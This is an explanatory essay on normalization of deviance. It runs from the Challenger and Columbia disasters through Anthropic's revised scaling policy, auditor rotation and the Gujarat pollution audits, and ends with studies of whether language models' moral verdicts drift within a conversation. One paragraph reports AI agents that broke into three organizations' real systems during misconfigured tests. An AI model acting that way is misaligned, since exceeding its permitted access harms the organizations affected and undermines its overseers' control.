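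The shuttle's safe returns were weak evidence that it was safe. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the program. If every flight had a one-in-50 chance of disaster, 24 in a row would end safely about 62% of the time, and even with a one-in-ten chance, 8% of the time. Nobody can tell from so short a record whether a vehicle is safe or will kill a crew within a few years. The damage to the O-rings was a more useful signal because it was getting worse.

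Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that 34 people in three places joined a telephone conference on the evening of January 27, 1986, about the launch of Challenger the next morning. The forecast for the night was 22°F. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how the engineers' firm lower limit of 53°F softened into a statement that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness". The engineers did not have enough data to persuade the managers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

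People noticed the damage to the seals. They measured it to a thousandth of an inch, and in July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that the seals could cause a catastrophe. The Challenger record therefore supports the claim that a group comes to accept more in small steps, but not the claim that it fails to notice those steps. People may not have noticed that their standard was shifting. The case also differs from the usual picture of wrongdoing. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarizes Vaughan's view that nobody broke the rules or knowingly gambled with lives. NASA had a procedure for waiving requirements, and managers followed it.

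### Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth because foam insulation from the external fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. NASA's original requirements did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but foam may have come loose on every mission, and the same part of the tank had shed foam on about 10% of the flights with usable images. Engineers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

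*Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* reports that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam, and listed schedule pressure and years of tight resources among the causes. The board also found that managers had let the lessons of Challenger lapse over 87 missions, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find 'echoes' of previous shuttle disaster*. NASA had fixed the old problem by redesigning the booster joint after 1986, but it apparently still handled new problems the same way.

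The board's finding does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, notes that she largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. The interpretation of the foam strikes therefore depends on her, though the record of them does not.

### Corruption, cost pressure and local habits

In *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, Ashforth and Anand (2003) proposed that groups settle into conduct outsiders would call corrupt through three processes that reinforce one another. A corrupt act becomes part of the routine, so people repeat it without deciding to. Members share excuses for it, a collective form of moral disengagement. Newcomers learn to see it as normal, sometimes through small steps. For example, a new buyer might accept a supplier's lunch because everyone does, then tickets to a game, and then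 find it hard to refuse when the supplier asks for something in return.

In the auction experiments described earlier, players who had to offer a banquet first were less likely to offer the serious bribe. Unlike those players, the new buyer has colleagues who approve of each step. But Ashforth and Anand built their account from cases and earlier theory, and did not test whether newcomers introduced to a practice gradually go further than newcomers who encounter all of it at once.

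In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the engineer Jens Rasmussen described an organization as moving within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, overloads its workers if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move the organization toward the third boundary, which is the hardest to see. The organization can therefore drift into danger even if everyone adapts sensibly to local conditions, without making excuses or shifting their standards. On this account, a safety campaign will work only for a while, because the two pressures are still there when it ends.

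Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) is about how two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. Snook used the term "practical drift" for people's slow departure from written rules. Helicopter crews, for example, had long entered the no-fly zone before the fighters had swept it, although written orders required the fighters to go first. Each unit's habits suited its own work, but on the rare day when the units depended on each other, each assumed that the others were following the original rules.

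It is dangerous for each unit to assume that the others will catch the errors it misses, because the units' miss rates multiply. Suppose five units check independently and each misses 10% of errors. Only one error in 100,000 gets past all five. If each unit becomes less careful because it trusts the other four, and now misses 30%, about one error in 400 gets through, which is 243 times as many.

### What hindsight does to the record

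Accident histories have the same weakness as famous scandals, because investigators start from the outcome and work backward. Vaughan herself made this point about both shuttles in *System Effects*. The shuttles were experimental vehicles, and every mission had anomalies on many parts, so damaged O-rings and loose foam did not stand out as the danger signals they later seemed to be. A table like the one above leaves out hundreds of other problems that managers accepted in the same way and that never hurt anyone.

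Many organizations also drift without disaster. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organizations, 300 are drifting, and drift raises the chance of a disaster from 1% to 3%. About nine of the drifting organizations and seven of the others will have a disaster. Drift will then appear in more than half of the accident reports, even though about 291 of the 300 drifting organizations will have had no disaster.

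Relaxing a rule after a run of good results can be right. Hospitals used to forbid patients to drink anything from midnight before surgery, and many shortened the limit for clear fluids after trials found no added harm. Those trials could have revealed a danger, while NASA had weaker evidence, from two dozen landings. So the objection doesn't refute Vaughan's account, but it does mean that a series of relaxed rules is not by itself proof of a mistake. A fairer test would compare the accident rates of organizations that relaxed their rules, whatever happened to them later, with those of organizations that didn't.

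### Anthropic's rewritten safety policy

AI companies publish dated versions of their safety rules, so anyone can measure how far the rules have shifted before the outcome is known. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to the original wording, reproduced in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this implicitly required the company to pause training if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the safety procedures.

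Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to do the latter on its own. The company will still delay a highly capable model to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

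Anthropic's main argument was that if one company stops alone, the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It added that government action had been slow and that some of the safeguards in the old policy might be impossible without collective action. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

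In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They worried that other companies would use it as an excuse, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". But existing safeguards stayed in place, and the new policy requires regular reports on the company's overall risk, including some models used only internally. The old pledge had also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a costly pause. On balance, Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of constraints to a promise the company wouldn't keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely were harsher, believing it had broken its commitments.

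### Whether an announced change is drift

The pledge weakened in steps. Williams and Freund point out that in 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended this exception to any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have kept thinking the pledge was binding. When Anthropic removed the pledge in 2026, Williams and Freund were less troubled partly because it had always been conditional. Their judgment may be sound, but it is also an example of how an earlier step makes a later one look small.

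Two smaller changes resemble NASA's handling of the rings more closely. In an October 2024 entry in its public version log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The new policy extended the deadline to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse. On February 10, 2026, the company wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold two weeks later and kept only a higher one. There may be good reasons for both changes, and Anthropic was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. In each case, though, the company changed a rule it had just broken or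 was finding hard to satisfy.

Anthropic announced these changes, but that alone doesn't rule out drift, since NASA's waivers were also official acts with signatures and supporting analyses. It matters more whether the people making the change knew how far they had moved from the original standard. Anthropic's leaders clearly knew this in February 2026, when they described the old commitment, said they were giving it up and explained why. Version 3.0 looks like a deliberate response to competition, which is closer to Rasmussen's cost pressure than to Vaughan's normalization of deviance.

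Publication also gives outsiders a chance to object, but whether they notice drift depends on which versions they compare. The log includes marked-up copies of several minor versions that show what changed since the version before. Someone looking for drift would need to compare each version with the one from 2023. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* makes this kind of comparison easier for individual goals, because it keeps each goal's original wording and date after the company completes or changes it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the thresholds that had changed since the previous report, so like the marked-up copies it shows the most recent changes.

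Not every change loosened the rules. Version 3.2, of April 2026, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside review of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The company's overall direction depends on which steps one counts. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes the dropped pledge, huge computing deals and a draft bill that would override parts of state law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with his own list, which includes a delayed model release and support for California's AI safety law. Both men selected events from the same history, much as accident investigators do.

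Anthropic has since slowed down without a rule that required it. In November 2026 it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, although Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. These decisions count against a simple story of decline, but the company still decides each time whether to slow down, which is the situation the 2023 pledge was supposed to prevent.

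### What the company noticed, and when

Anthropic has admitted to missing at least one gradual change. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, compares three versions of a paragraph in the company's filings for a share sale. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred. On November 10 it declared, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress.

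Relying on expectations makes sense when change is slow, because a trend in test scores becomes clear only after the research behind it is finished. The acceleration was also close enough to the threshold that experts could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

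The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents broke into real computer systems are weaker evidence about drift. Anadolu Agency reported that in late July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. The gap is about three months, but the date of a disclosure doesn't show when staff first noticed something wrong. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence that the model had bad goals. The company later walked the letter back. NASA's engineers had likewise attributed the first damaged ring to the putty, and adjusting the putty let them keep flying.

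## Auditor rotation, outside review and other fresh eyes

NASA's managers compared each damaged O-ring with damage they had already accepted, and Anthropic measures itself against rules that it can rewrite. One remedy for both is a reviewer who was not there for the earlier steps. Unlike reminders and honesty statements, which failed in large replications, this remedy does not rely on people to correct their own judgment.

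Rotation guarantees an auditor with no past approval to defend and no memory of earlier accounts that were slightly less misleading. It does not guarantee an auditor with less to lose by objecting, as one chosen by someone other than the client might have. If the client still pays, the new auditor has the same reason as the old one to see nothing wrong, and perhaps a stronger one, because a whole term of fees lies ahead.

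Newcomers also know less about the client. To report a problem, an auditor has to spot it and then object. Suppose, for illustration, that a long-serving auditor spots 80% of problems and objects to half of those, and so reports 40% of all problems. A newcomer who spots only 50% but objects to 90% of those reports 45%. But if fear of losing the client leads the newcomer to object to only 60%, the newcomer reports 30%, and investors would have been better off with the old auditor.

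### What the rules require

American law requires audit partners to rotate, while European law requires it of audit firms too. In the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals partly by limiting how long a partner can stay with a client. Section 203 forbids an accounting firm to audit a company if the lead partner, or the partner who reviews the audit, has worked on it in each of the company's five previous fiscal years. The firm itself can stay indefinitely.

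Read literally, that wording would let a partner return after one year away, because the partner would no longer have served in each of the previous five. The Securities and Exchange Commission closed this gap in *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, which requires lead and review partners to stay away for five years and limits partners to five or seven consecutive years on an audit, depending on their role. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) traces rotation to the 1970s, when the accounting profession adopted a seven-year limit for lead partners, with a two-year break.

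The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* covers "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Article 17, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, lets a company keep the same audit firm for at most ten years. Member states can extend this limit if the company puts the audit out to tender. Britain, then still a member, did so in *The Statutory Auditors and Third Country Auditors Regulations 2016*, which allow up to twenty years. The EU's committee of audit regulators, CEAOB, advises that a break of less than four years does not restart the count.

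The United States considered firm rotation twice. Section 207 of the 2002 act ordered a study, and in 2003 the government's General Accounting Office concluded that rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to improve audits, according to Lennox's *Auditor tenure and rotation* (2014). In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the regulator that the act created, asked for comments on the idea. Its chairman, James Doty, said the board's reviews were still finding "examples of seemingly unrestrained enthusiasm" among auditors, according to Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011). In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid a rotation rule. The bill did not become law, but the board dropped the idea without adopting a rule.

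### New partners in China

China is an unusually good place to study partner rotation because audit reports there name both the lead partner and the review partner, according to CUHK Business School's account of work by Lennox, Wu and Zhang. Their 2014 study looked at audit adjustments, which are corrections an auditor requires before a client publishes its accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in a new partner's first year, as you would expect from fresh eyes, and also in the departing partner's last year.

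The second result might arise because the departing partner, knowing that a successor will soon open the file, has a reason to correct problems in it or at least to stop adding to them. Fresh eyes can't explain it, because the departing partner has the longest history with the client. Zhang told ACCA's *Quality audit* (2018) that long relationships between auditor and client may undermine quality and that regulators could interrupt them through mandatory rotation. The research suggested that rotating partners could help without a change of firm.

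Two other Chinese studies found benefits only in some places. In *How Do Various Forms of Auditor Rotation Affect Audit Quality?*, Firth, Rui and Wu (2012) looked at modified audit opinions, in which the auditor does not fully approve the accounts. Mandatory partner rotation made these opinions more likely, but only in less developed regions, and mandatory firm rotation had no effect. In *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014) found that audit quality improved most in provinces with weak legal institutions and an audit market not dominated by a few firms. They found no improvement where legal institutions were stronger or the market was more concentrated. Rotation may therefore help most where auditors face few other restraints.

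In China, audit partners who had been rotated off a client could return after only two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that the old partner was more likely to return when the client had suffered larger audit adjustments just before the break ended, and that returning partners then tended to treat their former clients more favorably. One reading is that the new partners were making the corrections rotation is meant to produce, and that clients who disliked them got their old partners back.

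### New partners in the United States

The evidence from American companies is much less encouraging. Gipper and colleagues used confidential records that six large audit firms file with the oversight board, covering 3,333 companies from 2008 to 2014 and 3,852 changes of lead partner, 62% of them mandatory. They checked many signs of a poor audit, such as unusually large accounting estimates in reported profits, later corrections of published accounts, and faults that the board's inspectors found.

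On average these measures did not change over a partner's five years, except that companies announced more corrections of earlier accounts in the two years after a new partner arrived. A lack of data doesn't seem to explain the null result, since the tests could have detected a yearly change in total accounting estimates as small as 0.07% of a company's assets. The published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, again found little support for the idea that a new partner's fresh look improves audits. It covered 2,385 mandatory rotations, according to CPA Practice Advisor, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have overturned it.

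The exception deserves more weight than Gipper and colleagues gave it. A new partner has no earlier approval to defend, so of everything they measured, correcting old accounts is what that partner should be most willing to do. One unusual result among so many measures could be chance, but they cite another U.S. study with a similar finding. When the lead partner and the review partner left together, corrections were again more likely to be announced in the new team's first year.

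The study also can't show that long relationships are harmless. Every partner in the data had to leave after five years at most, so the study compares a partner's first year with the fifth and includes nobody who has signed a client's audits for fifteen years. Gipper and colleagues think five years may be short enough to prevent a serious decline. They also point to strict oversight and the risk of lawsuits in the United States, which would fit the Chinese finding that rotation helps less where the law is stronger.

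Audit firms may also have made their new partners less fresh by having them "shadow" the outgoing partner. For large, complex clients, the firm often picks the successor well before the change. Gipper and colleagues found signs of shadowing in the hours partners worked. Partners' total time on these clients rose in the outgoing partner's last year, and successors did not work the extra first-year hours seen at smaller clients. Shadowing is meant to pass on knowledge of the client, but it probably also passes on the outgoing partner's view of which practices are acceptable, so the successor starts with much the same reference point.

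Early, unplanned changes of audit partner give a misleading picture of rotation. In the year before these changes, companies were more likely to correct their accounts, and inspectors were more likely to find faults in the audit. Audit firms seem to remove some partners because their audits are poor. Researchers who mix these cases with mandatory rotations could credit the new partner with an improvement that came from removing a weak one.

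### What the newcomer has to learn

Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor at the University of Alabama, told Treasury & Risk that a new partner needs two to three years to get up to speed, and a new firm perhaps a year longer. On that estimate, a partner with a five-year limit spends 40% to 60% of the term learning, and a firm with a ten-year limit spends 30% to 40%. Hatfield's own research with two colleagues found that familiarity grows over time, but that rotating firms brought insignificant benefits beyond those of rotating partners. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge disagreed and considered the existing rule inadequate.

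In Gipper and colleagues' data, new partners worked more hours in their first year while fees fell, and then hours fell and fees rose over the rest of the term. The fee pattern was stronger where local audit firms competed more. So newcomers did extra work to make up for what they didn't know, which may be why quality did not suffer, but the client had bargaining power over them just when they were supposed to be most independent.

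The 431 changes of audit firm in the sample were more disruptive. In the first year, the new firm charged much less, worked many more hours, and was more likely to report a serious weakness in the client's internal controls. Inspectors were also more likely to find a fault in the new firm's audit. The additional reports of weaknesses seem to reflect a fresh look at the client, and the additional audit faults a loss of knowledge, although Gipper and colleagues think unfamiliarity with the client could explain both. Companies that change auditors by choice are also unusual, and some do so because they are already in trouble.

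Italy is a better test of compulsory rotation because it has limited audit firms to three terms of three years since the 1970s. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that reported earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a switch, which supports Hatfield's estimate. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found that auditors became more conservative in their third term, when they could no longer be reappointed.

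That last result separates the two effects of rotation. An auditor in the third term has the most earlier approvals to defend, but can no longer gain another term by pleasing the client. If defending earlier approvals were the main problem, audits should be worst in the third term, but they were apparently best. Both studies infer quality from patterns in company accounts, so they can't show whether any particular auditor noticed more. But together with the results for departing partners in China, they suggest that the end of a relationship improves audits at least as much as the start of a new one.

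### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed auditors' incentives in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private firm to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Audit firms already had to rotate, with none allowed to audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but this had not made the audits reliable. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were untrustworthy.

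Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors can't have been taking all the readings. They reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for dust and other particles in boiler smoke, and 73% of their readings were just below it, between 75% and 100% of the limit. When independent engineers measured the same plants, only 19% of readings were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

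The researchers and the regulator took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and randomly assigned about half to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so a plant could not buy a better report.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor.
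- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, engineers checked plants in both groups. Their results, for all pollutants together, were approximately as follows:

| | Plant hires and pays the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
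| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Excess in the auditors' figures | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

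Randomly assigned auditors were probably also newer to their plants than the auditors the plants had chosen, so fresh eyes may have contributed to the package's effect, but they are unlikely to be the main reason for it. Many auditors who charge less than it costs to measure pollution don't measure it, so they aren't misjudging it after years of gradual drift. The Gujarat result is therefore strong evidence that independence matters, but it provides little evidence about escalation by small steps.

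Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the four changes produced the results, because they introduced them as a package. They think some would fail alone. Without checks, for example, an auditor could keep a higher flat fee or pass it back to the plant. Two findings offer clues about the individual changes. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. And auditors whose readings the engineers had recently repeated became more accurate at plants that still hired them directly, apparently because they now thought someone might check there too.

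About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of this, and the reduction shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator rarely threatened to close plants that were slightly over the limit, or cut off their electricity, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold. Honest reports changed plants' behavior mainly when a serious penalty was likely.

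Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They warn that the results could weaken over time, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. The people who check the auditors may also need rotating, because they can build up a history with them. For financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books, the researchers suggest assignments longer than one year.

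### Compulsory leave in banks

Banks use a short form of rotation. In 1996 the Federal Reserve advised them to make employees in sensitive positions, such as traders, take at least two consecutive weeks away each year while someone else does their work. The absence is meant to expose frauds, many of which need daily maintenance. A trader who hides losses with fictitious deals has to keep replacing them before they fall due, and a colleague covering the desk will get the calls about deals that don't exist. Jérôme Kerviel, whose hidden trades cost the French bank Société Générale about €4.9 billion in 2008, had taken only a few days off in 2007.

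Compulsory leave works well for exposing something one person is hiding. It should do much less about a practice everyone on the desk has come to accept, because the colleague who steps in already shares the standard. Two weeks is also long enough to learn the local habits but perhaps not to question them, and the substitute may overlook a problem in the hope that a colleague will do the same for them next month. No controlled study appears to have measured how much wrongdoing compulsory leave uncovers, and the rule may work partly by deterring people who know someone else will take over their desk.

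### Standards that stay still

In the moving-reference model, a fixed written standard has the same effect as a fresh reviewer, because it keeps the point of comparison from moving with the client. But a fixed standard isn't enough on its own. In Gujarat, the limit for particles stayed at 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and auditors reported numbers just under it. A written limit is useful only if someone with no stake in the result does the measuring, and if the people struggling to meet the limit can't rewrite or waive it, as NASA's managers could.

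Another way to keep the baseline fixed is to show the reviewer all the cases at once. Harvard Magazine describes an experiment by Bazerman, van Geen and Bohnet in which people assessed job candidates. Those who saw one candidate at a time tended to favor men for mathematical tasks and women for verbal ones, while those who compared candidates side by side relied on past performance. The experiment tested hiring decisions, not fraud detection, and a side-by-side comparison could also mislead an auditor if every year in the file were equally bad. But an auditor who compares the year-four accounts with those from year one, not just year three, will see the total change.

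A new audit partner can inherit last year's accounts as the starting point, along with the predecessor's memo explaining them. The reading order could matter a good deal, because a partner who starts with the memo will probably look for reasons to agree with it. Checking the accounts against the rules first gives the partner a chance to form an independent view. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving the same year-four accounts to auditors who have seen no earlier years, auditors who have read the predecessor's file, and auditors who approved the earlier years themselves. If the auditors who read the file are as lenient as those who approved the earlier years, then replacing the auditor while handing over the file accomplishes very little.

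## Whether language models' moral judgments drift over a conversation

Researchers can't test the same human auditor on both the gradual and the abrupt version of a client's accounts without the auditor remembering the first version when reading the second. A language model normally keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so researchers can test the same model on both. They can also start a new conversation to easily get a judgment from a model that hasn't seen the earlier material, and they can write the conversation history that the model receives.

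### The test that would show a slope

A researcher could take a model through the gradual and abrupt versions of the auditor story in separate conversations, asking at each year of the story whether the auditor should sign. In a third conversation, the model would see only the year-four accounts. All three conversations would end with the same question, and the researcher would repeat each one often enough to compare approval rates.

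These invented results show how to read the comparison:

| Gradual | Abrupt | New conversation | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% | Small steps make the model more lenient, as the slippery-slope effect predicts |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | Any earlier conversation makes it more lenient, and the steps don't matter |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | A worsening record makes it more suspicious, as it should an auditor |

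Nobody in the penny-jar experiments judged a $14 estimate first, so those experiments had no equivalent of the new conversation. Without that condition, a gap between the gradual and abrupt groups could mean that the gradual change made people lenient or that the abrupt change made them strict.

Researchers could also find out why a model became lenient, which is much harder with people. In the gradual condition, the conversation history contains the model's own earlier approvals. Researchers can delete these, or replace them with refusals, and ask the last question again. If the leniency disappears, the model was following precedent, as in the induction mechanism. If it stays, reading about the milder acts was enough to cause it. Forgetting is a less likely explanation than it is with people, because the model receives the year-one accounts again along with those from year four, though it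 may give them little weight.

No published study appears to have run this test with all three conditions. Several have measured something close to it, but their results are hard to interpret without knowing how often a model changes its verdict for no reason.

### How steady a single verdict is

Chat software usually picks each word partly at random, so a model can give different verdicts on the same story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) judged whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict.

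Each of the four models judged every original post three times. Another model then rewrote the posts in eleven ways meant to preserve the conflict, and the four models judged each rewritten version once. The researchers counted a verdict on a rewritten post as changed if it differed from the model's most common verdict on the original.

| What changed in the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
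| Nothing (the three original verdicts did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark that made someone look better or worse | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concluded that trivial edits changed verdicts about as often as the models' verdicts varied across three runs without edits. This slightly understates the effect of the edits, because three verdicts have more chances to disagree than one new verdict has to differ from the majority. If a model's verdict varies between two options, a fourth run will differ from the majority only a third to two-thirds as often as the first three disagree. The 7.5% of verdicts that changed after trivial edits should therefore be compared with the roughly 3% to 5.5% that would change on a fourth run without edits. Trivial edits probably do change a few verdicts in every hundred,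 though far fewer than a new point of view does.

Similar caution applies to the 24.3%. The versions told from a new point of view dropped the forum's style and vocabulary, and the models received different instructions to match. Some of the changes could come from the instructions, which mattered a lot.

In a smaller sample, the researchers kept the story the same and changed only how they asked for a verdict. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system message, which holds standing instructions and comes before the user's text, changed 22.5% of verdicts overall and 39% for GPT-4.1. These rates would probably be lower for ordinary posts, because the sample contained equal numbers of posts for each of the four kinds of blame. Most ordinary posts lead to the verdict that the other person was at fault, which is the most stable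 verdict.

The largest change came from giving the models the story with no instructions. They blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when asked for a verdict. They mostly offered support and practical advice, and often gave no verdict.

If a model chats freely with someone about a quarrel and then has to give a formal verdict, its judgment may change sharply because the task changed, regardless of what came earlier in the conversation. Researchers studying drift could easily mistake this for a slippery slope, so the three conditions must use the same instructions and the same form of answer.

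Random changes are less of a problem because they go in both directions and mostly cancel out. Suppose a model judges 1,000 acts twice and changes 80 verdicts at random. Approvals will typically rise or fall by about nine, or 0.9 percentage points, so a rise of more than about two points is unlikely to be chance. Counting every changed verdict as drift would give a drift of 8% even if the model's standards had not changed.

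More reasoning does not reliably make verdicts steadier either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the smaller sample through four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and the four still changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

### Dilemmas that get worse

The closest thing to a gradual series is in *The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o write five-step dilemmas, starting from everyday moral norms, and kept 3,302 after checking them by hand. In one, you find a wallet when you badly need money. A stranger then claims it but doesn't seem to know it well, and finally pulls a knife and demands it. At each step the model chooses between two actions.

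Three models labeled each action with the value it served, such as care, fairness or loyalty, and Wu and colleagues used the majority label. They then measured how often each of nine models chose the action that served a given value, on a scale from −0.5 to +0.5. If the score is the share of times a model chose that action minus one half, zero means it chose the action half the time.

The models' preferences mostly stayed the same in direction but changed in strength. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score for fairness rose from +0.026 in the first step to +0.182 in the last, which would mean choosing fairness about 68% of the time instead of 53%. GPT-4o's score for liberty rose from −0.232 to −0.164, so it still usually chose against liberty, but less often. Scores for care stayed between +0.13 and +0.24 in all the models.

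Wu and colleagues wrote that no model's preference changed direction, but in their own figures Claude 3.5 Haiku's score for sanctity, a value concerned with purity, went from +0.02 to −0.083. The first score is so close to zero that the reversal may not mean much.

These changes are weak evidence of drift because the final dilemma differs from the first. A sensible person would also answer differently once the stranger had a knife. The stakes rise at each step, but nobody's misconduct has to get worse, so a model can change its answer without accepting anything it would have condemned earlier.

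The scores also depend on which values are paired at each step. On average, models chose fairness over loyalty 83% of the time, but over care only 48% of the time. A model with those preferences would choose fairness about 66% of the time if fairness were paired equally often with loyalty and care. If three-quarters of the pairings were with loyalty, it would choose fairness about 74% of the time, with no change in its preferences.

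Comparing the same two values at the first and last steps avoids this problem, and some of the rates changed a great deal. Llama 3 70B chose loyalty over sanctity 22% of the time in the first step and 59% in the last. DeepSeek-V3 chose authority over fairness 47% of the time in the first step and 26% in the last. The situations still differed between steps, so the earlier steps may not have caused these changes.

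To separate the two causes, researchers have to ask the final question both with and without the earlier steps. Wu and colleagues did compare three ways of supplying history:

- The model received each dilemma alone.
- The model received each dilemma with the earlier ones and its own choices.
- The model received all five dilemmas at once.

Wu and colleagues showed models each dilemma alone, which matches the new conversation, or with the earlier steps and choices, which matches the gradual condition. Models that saw each dilemma alone tended to favor care and were less consistent across steps, while those that saw all five at once tended to apply a single principle rigidly. Wu and colleagues thought that supplying the earlier steps and choices let models adapt while staying coherent. But the main text describes the results only in words, and without numbers for the final step, readers can't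 tell whether the history made the models more lenient. The study also had no abrupt condition.

They also concluded that models have no stable moral principles, partly because some preferences seemed circular. In DeepSeek-V3's case, care beat sanctity 59% of the time, sanctity beat fairness 57%, and care beat fairness 52%. These figures fit a single order of care, sanctity, fairness. The preferences would be circular only if fairness beat care.

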